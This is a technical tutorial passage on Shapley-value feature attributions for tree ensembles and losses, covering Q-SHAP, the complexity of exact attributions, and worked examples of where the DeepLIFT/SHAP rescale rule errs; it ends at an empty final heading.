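Squaring the output of a boosted ensemble creates products between its trees. *qshap* (Jiang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a package for R and Python that avoids these products by following the order in which the trees were trained. The package works with models from the XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost libraries. Its main output is each feature's share of R², the proportion of the variation in the labels that the model explains, but it can also return loss attributions for individual cases.

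Let $r_{k-1}$ be the residual before tree k, which is the label minus the prediction of all earlier trees. If the tree's output is $m_k$ and the learning rate is α, adding the tree changes the squared error by

$$(r_{k-1} - \alpha m_k)^2 - r_{k-1}^2 = \alpha^2 m_k^2 - 2\alpha\, r_{k-1}\, m_k$$

The package uses T<sub>1</sub> and T<sub>2</sub> for that tree alone to attribute this change to the features, then adds up the results for all trees. The intermediate losses cancel, so the attributions sum to the correct total. But the residual stays fixed while the package varies the coalition, so the earlier trees always make their full prediction, even when the features they use are supposed to be missing.

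An example with two trees and a learning rate of 1 shows the effect. Each tree has one test and an average output of zero. For the case being explained, the starting residual is 5. The first tree uses feature A and contributes 3, which lowers the squared error from 25 to 4. The second uses feature B and contributes 1, which lowers it from 4 to 1. The stage-by-stage method therefore gives −21 to A and −3 to B.

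For the Shapley values of the whole ensemble's loss, A must also be missing from the first tree whenever A is outside the coalition. B then lowers the loss from 25 to 16 if it comes first, and from 4 to 1 if it comes second.

| Method | Feature A | Feature B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage by stage, A's tree first | −21 | −3 | −24 |
| Stage by stage, B's tree first | −15 | −9 | −24 |
| Shapley values of the ensemble's loss | −18 | −6 | −24 |

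The stage-by-stage result depends on the order of the trees, although the order doesn't affect the model's predictions. The decomposition, which Jiang and colleagues call exact, is exact for each tree with its residual fixed and for the total, but the attributions are not generally the Shapley values of the ensemble's loss.

The gap shrinks if the features alternate across many small trees. If ten trees that each contribute 0.3 for A alternate with ten that each contribute 0.1 for B, the stage-by-stage method gives −18.3 and −5.7. Real ensembles may not alternate so evenly. Boosting tends to use the strongest features first, and those features get too much credit whenever later trees move the prediction in the same direction.

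Averaging over a dataset can also reduce the error. In the two-tree example, the error in each attribution is the product of the two trees' outputs, which is 3 here. This product averages to zero over many cases if the trees' outputs are uncorrelated. R² shares may therefore be much more accurate than attributions for individual cases. Jiang and colleagues got good results with Q-SHAP on simulated data, but the features were independent, so those results are weak evidence of how it handles correlated features.

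The leaf-pair formula also works for two leaves from different trees, so it can compute the ensemble's exact path-dependent attributions. But the algorithm would have to process every pair of trees, and 100 trees form 5,050 pairs, counting each tree paired with itself.

### How fast Q-SHAP is

Jiang and colleagues compared the running time of Q-SHAP with those of SAGE and SPVIM, another sampling-based method for measuring importance over a dataset. They used three real datasets, keeping only the top 100 features of the larger two because SAGE and SPVIM couldn't handle all the features.

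| Dataset | Q-SHAP | SAGE | SPVIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance costs, 8 features | 32 seconds | 6 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Prostate cancer severity, 100 genes | 128 seconds | 43 minutes | 67 hours |
| NVIDIA's daily share returns, 100 other stocks | 41 seconds | 26 hours | 138 hours |

SAGE and SPVIM work with any model, while Q-SHAP works only for tree models with squared error. The methods also treat missing features differently, so they don't estimate exactly the same quantities.

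The package has a much faster algorithm for oblivious trees, CatBoost's default type, in which every node at the same depth applies the same test. Cases that reach the same leaf have passed and failed the same tests, so they have the same output for every coalition, and the algorithm needs only one calculation per leaf. A tree of depth 6 also uses at most six features, so the algorithm can list all 64 coalitions.

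With 100 trees of depth 6, explaining 1,000 cases took about 0.09 seconds on one core of a laptop, and explaining 100,000 took 0.14 seconds. This was faster than training the model. In tests with different depths and sample sizes, the new algorithm was between 26.5 and 590.9 times as fast as the general one, and their results differed only by rounding error.

### Which attributions are hard to compute

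Exact attributions of the raw output are now fast to compute, even for very large datasets. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) computed interventional attributions for 3 million cases with 5 million background samples in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. They estimate that the SHAP package would have taken eight years. They also warn that, for trees, SHAP silently uses only the first 100 rows of a larger background dataset.

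Their algorithm uses linearity to handle each tree separately and to group background samples that follow the same branches. A non-linear loss isn't a sum over trees, so the trees can't be handled separately. Squared error can be written as a sum over pairs of leaves, but the logistic function and the log loss can't.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that, when the features are independent, computing a function's Shapley values is as hard as computing its average. By the sum property, subtracting the attributions from the prediction gives the average, so computing the average is no harder than computing the attributions. Conversely, the attributions can be recovered from a modest number of averages, each computed with different probabilities for the feature values.

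The average is easy to compute for linear regression and for sums of trees. For logistic regression it is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. No known algorithm does this in time polynomial in the size of the problem. This is true even if the features are independent and each has two equally likely values. Multiplying the model's coefficients by a large number makes the logistic function almost a step, so the number of combinations of feature values with a positive score can be calculated from the average probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues' proof relates this count to the number of ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

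Their equivalence covers any function of the features, including the loss for a fixed label. The formula above is simple because the average squared error of a linear regression depends only on the mean and variance of its output. Log-loss attributions for logistic regression are hard to compute for much the same reason as probability attributions. With very large coefficients, the log loss is nearly constant on one side of zero and nearly linear on the other. Its averages at three neighbouring thresholds are then enough to count the combinations of feature values that score exactly zero.

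Using only one reference sample doesn't always make exact attributions tractable. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares trees that add up their outputs with trees that vote on a class. With one reference sample, exact attributions take polynomial time for the sum but are NP-hard for the majority vote. The proof starts from a logic puzzle with m conditions that must all hold at once. It uses one tree per condition, which votes yes if the condition holds, and m − 1 trees that always vote no, so a yes majority requires every condition to hold. It also adds a feature that must be present for any tree to vote yes. That feature's attribution is positive exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so computing it would show whether a solution exists.

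For neural networks with logistic units, Marzouk and colleagues use voting games, in which each player has a number of votes and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. It is hard in general to decide whether a player ever changes the outcome. A decision based on a linear score is such a game, where each feature's votes are the amount it adds to the score and the quota is the distance from the reference sample's score to the cutoff. So attributions for the linear score itself are trivial to compute, but it can be hard to tell whether a feature's attribution for the decision is nonzero.

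*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) finds the same contrast for additive models whose features each take a limited set of values. Computing Shapley values takes polynomial time for the model's sum but is #P-hard when a cutoff turns that sum into a class. The paper also shows that rounding the model's coefficients can make the problem manageable.

Rounding helps because it gives many coalitions the same output. With one reference sample, the analyst can add the features one at a time and count how many coalitions of each size reach each possible total. Suppose a model has 50 features, and every coalition's log-odds lie between −10 and 10. Rounding each feature's contribution to 0.01 leaves 2,001 possible totals, so the table of counts has about 100,000 entries, while there are about 10<sup>15</sup> coalitions. The analyst can use the same counts for a decision,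 a probability or a log loss by applying the transform to each total. The attributions are exact for the rounded model.

Sampling is still possible, because these results concern exact values in the worst case. The error of permutation sampling depends on how much a feature's marginal contributions vary, not on the number of coalitions. For the kidney model with 333 features, 1,000 random orders would take 333,001 model calls per patient. That is manageable for one patient, but 10,000 patients would take about 3.3 billion calls.

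## The rescale rule: a fast approximation for any transform

Explaining 10,000 patients' losses by permutation sampling would take billions of runs of the kidney model. The rescale rule is much faster because it starts from the output attributions, which TreeSHAP computes quickly, and never evaluates the loss on a partial coalition, but its results are only approximate. People who request probability or loss attributions from the SHAP library get these approximations, often without realizing it.

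Let g be the transform, x the case to explain and b a reference sample. The rule has three steps:

1. Compute the output attributions $\phi_i(f, x, b)$, which compare x with b alone.
2. Multiply all of them by the change in g divided by the change in the output.
3. Repeat for each reference sample and average the results.

$$\phi_i(g \circ f) \approx \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \phi_i\big(f, x, b^{(r)}\big)\;\frac{g(f(x)) - g(f(b^{(r)}))}{f(x) - f(b^{(r)})}$$

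For each reference, the output attributions sum to f(x) − f(b), which cancels the denominator, so the rescaled attributions sum to exactly g(f(x)) − g(f(b)). Averaging them over all references gives attributions that sum to g(f(x)) minus the average of g(f(b)). When g is a loss, this is the total for the average-loss game, so the rule approximates the attributions of that game.

The table applies the rule to the loan model for a borrower who missed a payment, has high debt and later defaults. There are two reference borrowers.

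| Reference borrower | Change in output | Change in log loss | Multiplier | Missed payment | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no missed payment, low debt | 3 | −1.186 | −0.395 | −0.989 | −0.198 |
| missed payment, low debt | 1 | −0.186 | −0.186 | 0 | −0.186 |
| Average | | | | −0.494 | −0.192 |

The exact attributions are −0.547 and −0.140. With the first reference, the rule keeps the raw output's five-to-one ratio between the missed payment and the debt, while the exact ratio is about twelve to one. Under the rule, this ratio changes only through averaging over references.

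For squared error, the multiplier simplifies to f(x) + f(b) − 2y, which also appeared in the formula for linear regression. The rule is therefore exact for squared error if the model is additive. If the model has interactions, the rule is generally approximate, because the output attributions no longer determine the loss attributions.

### From neural networks to trees

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced the rule for neural networks in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, as part of a method called DeepLIFT. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. A typical unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, then applies a non-linear function to that sum.

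DeepLIFT runs the network on the case being explained and on a reference input, and records how much each unit's value differs between the two. It then works backwards from the output, dividing each difference among the values that fed into it. In a weighted sum, each input gets its weight times its own difference. A unit's non-linear function has only one input, so that input gets the whole difference. The rescale rule expresses this as a multiplier for each unit, the difference in the function's output divided by the difference in its input.

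Multipliers combine like derivatives in the chain rule of calculus. If an input x affects an output z through several intermediate units $y_j$, then

$$m_{x \to z} = \sum_j m_{x \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to z}$$

A single backward pass through the network therefore gives the contribution of every input.

Shrikumar and colleagues used differences instead of derivatives because a derivative can be zero even when an input matters. For example, suppose the output is the sum of two inputs but can't exceed 1, and both inputs rise from 0 to 1. When both inputs are 1, a small change in either has no effect on the output, so both derivatives are zero. DeepLIFT gives each input 0.5, which is also its Shapley value.

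Shrikumar and colleagues called DeepLIFT a fast approximation of Shapley values and credited Lundberg and Lee's earlier work for the connection. But they advised against using it to explain a probability. In their example, the log-odds are the sum of two inputs with reference values of 0. If the inputs are 50 and 0, the first contributes 0.5 to the probability. If both are 100, the first contributes only 0.25, although its contribution to the log-odds has doubled. Exact Shapley values match these contributions in both cases, so the objection is to explaining probabilities at all, not to the rescale rule.

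Lundberg and Lee adapted DeepLIFT in their 2017 SHAP paper and called the result Deep SHAP. According to *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, which they later wrote with Hugh Chen, the original description was brief and informal, and the method was DeepLIFT with the average of the background samples as its reference. For non-linear models, this isn't the same as averaging the attributions over many references.

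Another drawback of using one reference is that a feature with the same value in the case and the reference always gets zero attribution. Chen, Lundberg and Lee showed this with an image classifier. When the reference was an all-black image, the black pixels of dark objects got almost no attribution. When they averaged over 1,000 random training images, these pixels got a large share. Later users of Deep SHAP also average over references. *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, for example, used 50 random samples.

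Lundberg and colleagues extended the rule to trees in 2019, with an algorithm called Independent Tree SHAP. "Independent" refers to the assumption that the missing features don't depend on the known ones. The usual name is now "interventional", both in SHAP and in newer libraries such as shapiq. SHAP's notebook on explaining a loss still uses the old name in its text and the new one in its code.

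### Walking two samples down a tree

The rule needs a separate set of output attributions for each reference sample. Independent Tree SHAP gets them by following the case and one reference down each tree together:

1. If both samples pass the test at a node, or both fail it, follow them to the next node.
2. If they go different ways, explore both branches. On the case's branch, mark the feature as taken from the case. On the other branch, mark it as taken from the reference.
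3. If the path has already marked the feature, follow only the sample it came from.
4. At each leaf, count the marked features. Let n be their number and a the number taken from the case.

A coalition leads to a given leaf only if it contains all of the features taken from the case and none of those taken from the reference. Adding the last missing case feature brings the prediction to this leaf, and adding a reference feature takes it away. If the leaf's value is c, the Shapley formula gives

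$$\text{each case feature: } +\frac{(a-1)!\,(n-a)!}{n!}\,c \qquad\quad \text{each reference feature: } -\frac{a!\,(n-a-1)!}{n!}\,c$$

We can see this in the loan model by combining its two trees into one that tests first for a missed payment and then for high debt. We explain the borrower with both problems, using a reference that has neither.

| Leaf | Value | Taken from the case | Taken from the reference | Missed payment | Debt |
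|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no missed payment | −1 | none | missed payment | +1 | 0 |
| missed payment, low debt | 1 | missed payment | debt | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| missed payment, high debt | 2 | both | none | +1 | +1 |
| Sum | | | | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The sums are the output attributions found earlier by listing the coalitions.

The weights use n, which differs between leaves, although the Shapley formula uses the total number of features d. Laberge and Pequignot, who gave the first complete proof that the algorithm is correct, justify this with a lemma about features that make no difference. Let W(k, d) be the Shapley weight of a coalition of k features out of d. If one feature makes no difference, each coalition of the others appears twice in the formula, once with that feature and once without it. The two weights add up to the weight in a game without it:

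$$W(k, d) + W(k+1, d) = W(k, d-1)$$

Repeating this removes every feature that can't affect whether a coalition reaches the leaf.

Each leaf passes one positive and one negative amount up to its parent, which avoids updating every marked feature separately at every leaf. At a node where the case and the reference take different branches, the algorithm credits the tested feature with the positive amount from the case's branch and the negative amount from the reference's branch. It then adds up the amounts from both branches and passes the totals up. Each node takes a fixed amount of work, so the running time is proportional to the number of trees times the number of references times the number of leaves per tree.

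Lundberg and colleagues used 200 references in their experiments. The kidney model has 2,300 trees with at most 32 leaves each, so explaining one patient takes at most about 15 million leaf visits. Permutation sampling with 1,000 orders would take about 766 million evaluations of individual trees. The work in path-dependent TreeSHAP is proportional to the number of trees times leaves times the square of the depth. For trees five tests deep, that is 25 units per leaf instead of one for each of the 200 references, which would take one-eighth as long if a unit takes the same time in both algorithms.

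Applying the transform adds very little computation, since each reference needs only one more value of g and one multiplication per feature. But it rules out some shortcuts. For example, Nadel and Wettenstein's grouping of references doesn't carry over directly, because references that follow the same branches of one tree can have different outputs from the whole ensemble, and therefore different multipliers.

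### Why path-dependent attributions don't fit the rule

Calculating the multiplier requires f(b), the ensemble's output for a specific reference b. Path-dependent TreeSHAP has no such output, because its averages over branches don't correspond to any one person's record passing through all the trees.

Path-dependent attributions would have the wrong total for the average-loss game if an analyst treated the average output as if it came from a single reference and multiplied the attributions by one number. Interventional attributions also have the wrong total if the analyst averages them before rescaling. In the loan example, the two references have outputs of −1 and 1, which average to 0. If the borrower defaults, the log loss at 0 is 0.693, but the average of the two references' losses is 0.813. Rescaling the averaged output attributions of 1.25 and 0.75 gives −0.354 and −0.212, which sum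 to −0.566 instead of −0.686.

This total is correct for the loss of the average log-odds, so the shortcut could serve as a rough approximation for that game. But the single multiplier would keep the ratio between the features' attributions the same as in the raw output.

### A rule for a series of models

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* extends the rescale rule to any sequence of models in which each stage's outputs are the next stage's inputs. The stages can be linear models, neural networks or tree ensembles. A loss is a final stage with one input, the raw output, with the label held fixed.

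The method works backwards from the last stage, one reference at a time. Let $h_1, \dots, h_k$ be the stages, and let $\Delta^i_c$ be the difference in output c of stage i between the case and the reference. Each stage needs an attribution method that divides this difference among the stage's own inputs. Let $D^i_{ac}$ be the part that goes to input a. If $\psi^i_a$ is the amount of the final change credited to input a of stage i, then

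$$\psi^k_a = D^k_a, \qquad \psi^i_a = \sum_c D^i_{ac}\,\frac{\psi^{i+1}_c}{\Delta^i_c} \quad \text{for } i < k$$

The attributions for the original features are $\psi^1_a$. If $\Delta^i_c$ is zero, the rule sets the fraction to zero.

For example, a bank's model might use a fraud score from another company. Suppose an applicant's fraud score is 0.3 higher than a reference applicant's, and the bank attributes a 0.6 increase in the log-odds of default to this difference. If the fraud company attributes 0.2 of the difference to the age of the applicant's oldest account and 0.1 to a recently opened account, these features get 0.4 and 0.2 of the 0.6.

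The bank and the fraud company can keep their models private from each other as long as they use the same references and exchange the scores' attributions. Chen, Lundberg and Lee simulated this with a fraud model, a credit model and a bank model. Sampling methods would need access to all three models at once.

The sum property holds at every stage, by induction. At the last stage it holds by assumption, because the stage's own attribution method satisfies it. For an earlier stage, add up the attributions of all its inputs:

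$$\sum_a \psi^i_a = \sum_c \frac{\psi^{i+1}_c}{\Delta^i_c} \sum_a D^i_{ac} = \sum_c \frac{\psi^{i+1}_c}{\Delta^i_c}\,\Delta^i_c = \sum_c \psi^{i+1}_c$$

The middle step uses only the sum property of stage i, so the total stays the same from the last stage back to the original features. Setting the fraction to zero when $\Delta^i_c = 0$ doesn't discard any attribution, because an input that equals its reference value gets none in the next stage.

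The appendix of *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* also shows that the rule gives exact Shapley values if every stage is linear. Each stage multiplies its inputs by a table of coefficients, and the rule's divisions cancel the intermediate differences. Each feature's attribution is then its coefficient in the combined model times its difference from the reference, which is its Shapley value in a linear model.

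In general, however, the result depends on how a calculation is divided into stages. Shrikumar and colleagues discuss a small network that computes the smaller of two inputs as

$$\min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \max(0,\; i_1 - i_2)$$

If the inputs are 5 and 3 and the references are 0, the difference $i_1 - i_2$ is 2 and the multiplier for the maximum is 1. The rule attributes 5 − 5 = 0 to the first input and 3 to the second. But the output stays at 0 until both inputs rise above 0, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5. Interventional TreeSHAP is exact, so it would attribute 1.5 to each input of a decision tree with the same outputs.

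Chen, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that their method is biased and that its results can depend on how a model is built as well as on its outputs. They recommend it mainly for debugging and for finding patterns worth further study, especially when models are large. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest exact methods or simpler models where possible. The rescale rule's advantage is speed, as it explained the loss of a mortality model roughly 100 times faster than the sampling methods they compared it with.

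An ensemble followed by a loss is a simpler case than a deep network. TreeSHAP divides the raw output exactly and the loss has only one input, so all of the error comes from combining the two stages. This error arises because the rule treats every unit of the raw output as having the same effect on the loss.

### One group or two

Chen, Lundberg and Lee describe the rescale rule as the simplest of a family of approximations. Each approximation splits the features into K groups, computes the exact Shapley value of each group, and divides that value among the group's features in proportion to their contributions to a linear score. The rescale rule has only one group, which gets the entire change in g, so the rule evaluates g only at the reference and the case.

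RevealCancel, another DeepLIFT rule, has two groups: the features that raise the score and those that lower it. Let t be the reference score, P the total of the positive contributions and Q the total of the negative ones. The positive group's share of the change is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[g(t + P) - g(t)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[g(t + P + Q) - g(t + Q)\big]$$

The formula for the negative group swaps P and Q. Together, the two formulas evaluate g at four points instead of two. K groups require 2<sup>K</sup> points, so ten groups would require 1,024. With one feature per group, the result is exact for a linear score, but it takes as much computation as listing every coalition.

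The second group matters most when features cancel out. Suppose the reference log-odds are 0, feature A adds 2, and feature B subtracts 2, so the probability starts and ends at 0.5.

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| One group, with 0/0 set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| One group, with the slope of g in place of 0/0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Two groups | +0.381 | −0.381 |
| Exact Shapley values | +0.381 | −0.381 |

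The first row uses Chen, Lundberg and Lee's convention, and the second uses DeepLIFT's. Both satisfy the sum property because the total change is zero. DeepLIFT uses the slope whenever a unit's input is very close to its reference value, which also avoids numerical errors from dividing by a tiny number. With the first convention, attributions can jump to zero when the two outputs become exactly equal.

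RevealCancel also gives 1.5 to each input in the example with the smaller of 5 and 3. In tests by Shrikumar and colleagues, it was better than the rescale rule at finding the pixels that distinguish one handwritten digit from another. On simulated DNA sequences, however, using RevealCancel throughout the network gave noisier results than using the rescale rule in the early layers and RevealCancel only in a later one. Many of the early units detect short patterns and stay inactive if the pattern is absent. The rescale rule gives zero to the inputs of these inactive units, while RevealCancel can credit positive and negative inputs that cancelled each other. Shapley values would credit them too, so the rescale rule gave a more readable explanation here despite approximating Shapley values less accurately.

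The two-group formula is harder to justify for trees. An analyst could apply it to the sums of the positive and negative output attributions with almost no extra computation, but if the features interact, these sums may not match the output of any actual coalition. Running the model with only the positive group known, and then with only the negative group known, would give the real outputs, but it requires two more model calls per reference.

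### The options in the SHAP library

For tree models, SHAP's TreeExplainer has a setting called `model_output`, with three main options:

- `"raw"`, the default, explains the trees' own output.
- `"probability"` explains the predicted probability.
- `"log_loss"` explains the log loss for a known label.

The last two work only with the interventional variant and need background data. Since version 0.47, the library has had an automatic mode that uses the interventional variant if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent variant otherwise.

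Some models don't need the probability option. A scikit-learn random forest already outputs probabilities, averaged over its trees, so its raw-output attributions are exact probability attributions. XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers return log-odds by default, so the option transforms their output.

To explain the loss, the user passes the labels to `shap_values`, the function that computes the attributions, through an argument called `y`. A minimal example in Python is:

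```python
explainer = shap.TreeExplainer(
    model, background,
    feature_perturbation="interventional",
    model_output="log_loss")
values = explainer.shap_values(X, y)
```

These are the labels of the cases in `X`. The background data needs no labels. In SHAP's own demonstration the total is the ordinary log loss, so the documentation is misleading when it describes the result as explaining the logarithm of the loss. SHAP's interaction values, which split the attributions between pairs of features, don't yet support losses.

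The documentation describes what these options return but not how the library calculates it. In their paper, Lundberg and colleagues present Independent Tree SHAP as their algorithm for non-linear transforms and state that it uses Deep SHAP's approximation. Users can check which method their version of the library uses by testing it on a model small enough to calculate by hand. For the loan model's probability, with the borrower who has neither problem as the only reference, the rescale rule gives 0.51 for the missed payment and 0.10 for the debt, while an exact calculation gives 0.54 and 0.07.

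Other libraries also approximate. The documentation of interpret-community's *interpret_community.shap.tree_explainer module* describes a probability option in which log-odds values are "approximately scaled to probabilities".

By default, SHAP checks that the attributions and the baseline sum to the model's output, but currently only when it explains the raw output. For probabilities and losses, users have to do this check themselves. It can reveal mistakes such as labels in the wrong order, but not whether the split between features is accurate, because the rescale rule always produces the right total.

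## How far the rescale rule can be wrong, and how to check it

The rescale rule is inaccurate when a feature changes the model's output mostly where the transform's slope differs from the average slope that the rule applies to all features. In four examples that can be checked by hand, the error ranges from none to a wrong sign.

### Probabilities: a small error

SHAP's notebook *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* uses a made-up model with four features. The model adds 1 to its raw output if feature A is above 0, and 100 if feature B is above 1.5. The other two features have no effect. The notebook explains a case where neither condition holds, so the raw output is 0 and the probability is 0.5. The background data is 500 random rows.

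The attributions for the raw output are −0.506 for A and −6.0 for B. For the probability they are −0.113 and −0.027, so the most important feature changes from B to A. The notebook computes both sets with KernelSHAP, which is exact here because four features have only 16 coalitions.

The notebook doesn't use the rescale rule, but we can work out what the rule would give from the notebook's results. The raw attributions show that A is above its threshold ("on") in 50.6% of the background rows and B in 6%. The probability attributions then imply that both are on in 3% of the rows.

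| Reference row | Share of rows | Change in output | Change in probability | Exact: A | Exact: B | Rule: A | Rule: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only A on | 47.6% | −1 | −0.231 | −0.231 | 0 | −0.231 | 0 |
| only B on | 3% | −100 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| both on | 3% | −101 | −0.5 | −0.116 | −0.384 | −0.005 | −0.495 |
| neither on | 46.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | −6.506 | −0.140 | −0.113 | −0.027 | −0.110 | −0.030 |

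The rule is wrong only when both features are on. The probability is then almost exactly 1, and turning A off has no effect while B stays on. Once B is off, turning A off lowers the probability from 0.731 to 0.5. A's exact attribution is the average of 0 and −0.231, or −0.116. The rule divides the total change of −0.5 in the ratio of the features' effects on the raw output, 1 to 100, which gives A 4% of its exact attribution.

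The overall error is small because these rows make up only 3% of the background. In the other rows, at most one feature affects the output, so the rule is exact. In a model with dozens of features, most references differ from the case in several features that matter, so the exact rows do much less to limit the overall error.

Rescaling the averaged attributions by a single factor would be much worse. The factor is −0.140/−6.506 = 0.0215, which gives −0.011 for A and −0.129 for B. These values have the right sum but reverse the ranking of A and B.

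### Squared error with an additive model: no error

The rescale rule is exact when the output is additive and the loss is squared error, because its multiplier is then the same as in the exact formula for linear regression. In the earlier example, A adds 3 to a baseline output of 0, B subtracts 1, and the label is 2. The loss falls by 4 while the output rises by 2, so the multiplier is −2, which gives the exact loss attributions of −6 for A and +2 for B.

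This works because the slope of the squared error changes at a constant rate. The slope of the log loss doesn't, so the rule is only approximate for that loss even when the model is additive. Expanding the loss g around the midpoint $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(f(x)+f(b))$ gives the leading term of the error:

$$\text{exact} - \text{rule} \;\approx\; \frac{g'''(m)}{12}\; a_i\Big(\sum_j a_j^2 - a_i \sum_j a_j\Big)$$

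The error is zero if all features contribute equally. It grows quickly as the contributions get larger because it involves products of three of them. It also tends to be larger when contributions have opposite signs, because the two terms in the bracket then cancel less.

If the same outputs are log-odds, the results for the log loss are:

| | Exact: A | Exact: B | Rule: A | Rule: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
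| Label 0 | 2.085 | −0.651 | 2.151 | −0.717 |
| Label 1 | −0.915 | 0.349 | −0.849 | 0.283 |

Every error is 0.066 in size, compared with 0.091 from the formula. The label doesn't affect the size, because it only adds a linear term to the loss, and the rule is exact for linear terms. But B's attribution is smaller for label 1, so its relative error rises from 10% to 19%.

### An interaction: the wrong sign

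Interactions in the raw output can cause much larger errors. Suppose the label is 2, and the model outputs 0 with neither feature, 3 with feature 1 alone, 0 with feature 2 alone, and 2 with both.

| Known features | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4 |
| feature 1 | 3 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 0 | 4 |
| both | 2 | 0 |

Feature 1 raises the output by 3 if it comes first and by 2 if it comes second, so its output attribution is 2.5. Feature 2 contributes 0 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its output attribution is −0.5. The multiplier is (0 − 4)/(2 − 0) = −2, so the rule gives loss attributions of −5 and +1.

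The exact calculation uses the squared errors in the table. Feature 1 lowers the loss by 3 or 4, an average change of −3.5. Feature 2 leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it by 1, an average change of −0.5. The rescale rule therefore gives feature 2 the wrong sign. An engineer who trusted the rule might remove feature 2 as harmful, even though learning feature 2 never raises the loss in this comparison.

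The mistake arises because feature 2 lowers the output only after feature 1 has pushed it past the label, when lowering it reduces the loss. The rule instead uses the average slope between outputs of 0 and 2, which implies that lowering the output increases the loss.

There is no upper limit to this error. The table shows what happens if only the output for feature 1 alone changes.

| Output with feature 1 alone | Exact: feature 1 | Exact: feature 2 | Rule: feature 1 | Rule: feature 2 |
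|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3.5 | −0.5 | −5 | +1 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 | −6 | +2 |
| 10 | +28 | −32 | −12 | +8 |

When this output is 4, the two features are interchangeable in the loss, so the Shapley value gives them equal shares, but the rule gives them opposite signs. When the output is 10, the rule gets both signs wrong.

### Contributions that cancel: no attribution at all

In the last example, A adds 3 to a baseline output of 0 and B subtracts 3, with a label of 2 again.

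| Known features | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4 |
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | −3 | 25 |
| A and B | 0 | 4 |

A lowers the loss by 3 if it comes first and by 21 if it comes second, so its exact attribution is −12. B raises the loss by 21 if it comes first and by 3 if it comes second, so its exact attribution is +12. Together they change neither the output nor the loss, so the rescale rule's multiplier is 0/0. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* sets it to zero, which gives both features an attribution of 0. DeepLIFT instead uses the derivative of g, which gives a multiplier of 2 × (0 − 2) = −4 and yields the exact attributions.

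If B subtracted 2.99 instead of 3, the multiplier would be −3.99 under either convention, and the rule would give −11.97 and +11.93, which are exact. Shrikumar and colleagues noticed that zero multipliers cause a similar problem in the part of DeepLIFT that handles weighted sums. If the total change in an input is zero because its positive and negative parts cancel, a zero multiplier keeps the sum correct but gives neither part any credit. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore use half the input's weight instead.

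The rule can also make large errors when outputs are close but not equal, and the derivative doesn't help there. Suppose the log-odds start at 0, feature A adds 6 and feature B subtracts 5.5. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.622, so the multiplier is 0.122/0.5 = 0.245. The rule gives probability attributions of +1.47 and −1.35, while the exact values are +0.56 and −0.44. The rule's values are impossible because no feature can change a probability by more than 1. Averaging over many references can hide such values.

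### Errors measured on real models

TruEra, a company whose explanation tool competes with SHAP, published a benchmark that measures the rule's error for probabilities. TruEra trained an XGBoost model with 100 trees on credit data, then explained 20 cases with background sets of different sizes. The table gives the absolute error summed over all features and averaged over the cases.

| Method | 1 reference | 500 references | 5,000 references |
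|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, probability | 0.110 | 0.080 | 0.077 |
| KernelSHAP, probability | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| TreeSHAP, log-odds | 0 | 0.392 | 0.358 |
| KernelSHAP, log-odds | 0.120 | 0.074 | 0.075 |

The column for one reference gives the clearest measure of the rule's error. The benchmark took its "true" probability attributions from TruEra's sampling method, run with three million samples. KernelSHAP, a separate method, came much closer to them than TreeSHAP did, so TreeSHAP's larger error is probably real. For log-odds, the benchmark used TreeSHAP's own values as the truth, so TreeSHAP's zero error there is not independent evidence.

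The other columns mix two kinds of error. According to TruEra, TreeSHAP used at most 100 of the background rows, which explains why its log-odds attributions were also wrong. The logistic function's slope is at most 0.25, so a log-odds error of 0.392 corresponds to a probability error of about 0.1 or less. The smaller background could therefore account for most of the 0.080.

The benchmark is small, and its KernelSHAP results cover only 10 of the 20 cases. It also doesn't report how often TreeSHAP got the most important feature wrong.

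Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested loss attributions on a model that predicts mortality. For 1,000 people from the training data, they replaced features one at a time with average values, in the order each method ranked them. Replacing the features that lower the loss should raise it quickly. The rescale rule did better than the sampling methods IME and KernelSHAP when they replaced these features, and about as well as the others when they replaced the features that raise the loss.

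These results suggest that the rule usually ranks features reasonably well. But the rule only approximates the Shapley values that IME and KernelSHAP estimate directly, so its better score probably comes from sampling error in those methods or from the test, which doesn't measure closeness to Shapley values. The test also averages over many people, so it could miss wrong signs in individual cases.

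### Why a correct sum proves nothing about the split

The rescale rule's attributions always add up to the right total, so checking their sum can't show whether the rule splits that total correctly. Sarpong and Commey call this check trivial for methods that guarantee the sum by design.

In the interaction example, the correct total is −4. The exact attributions of −3.5 and −0.5 pass the check, but so do the rule's −5 and +1, and so would −100 and +96. The rule's attributions would pass even if the output attributions were wrong, as long as the output attributions added up to the change in output. Checking how the total is split requires values from another method.

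### Comparing the rule with sampling

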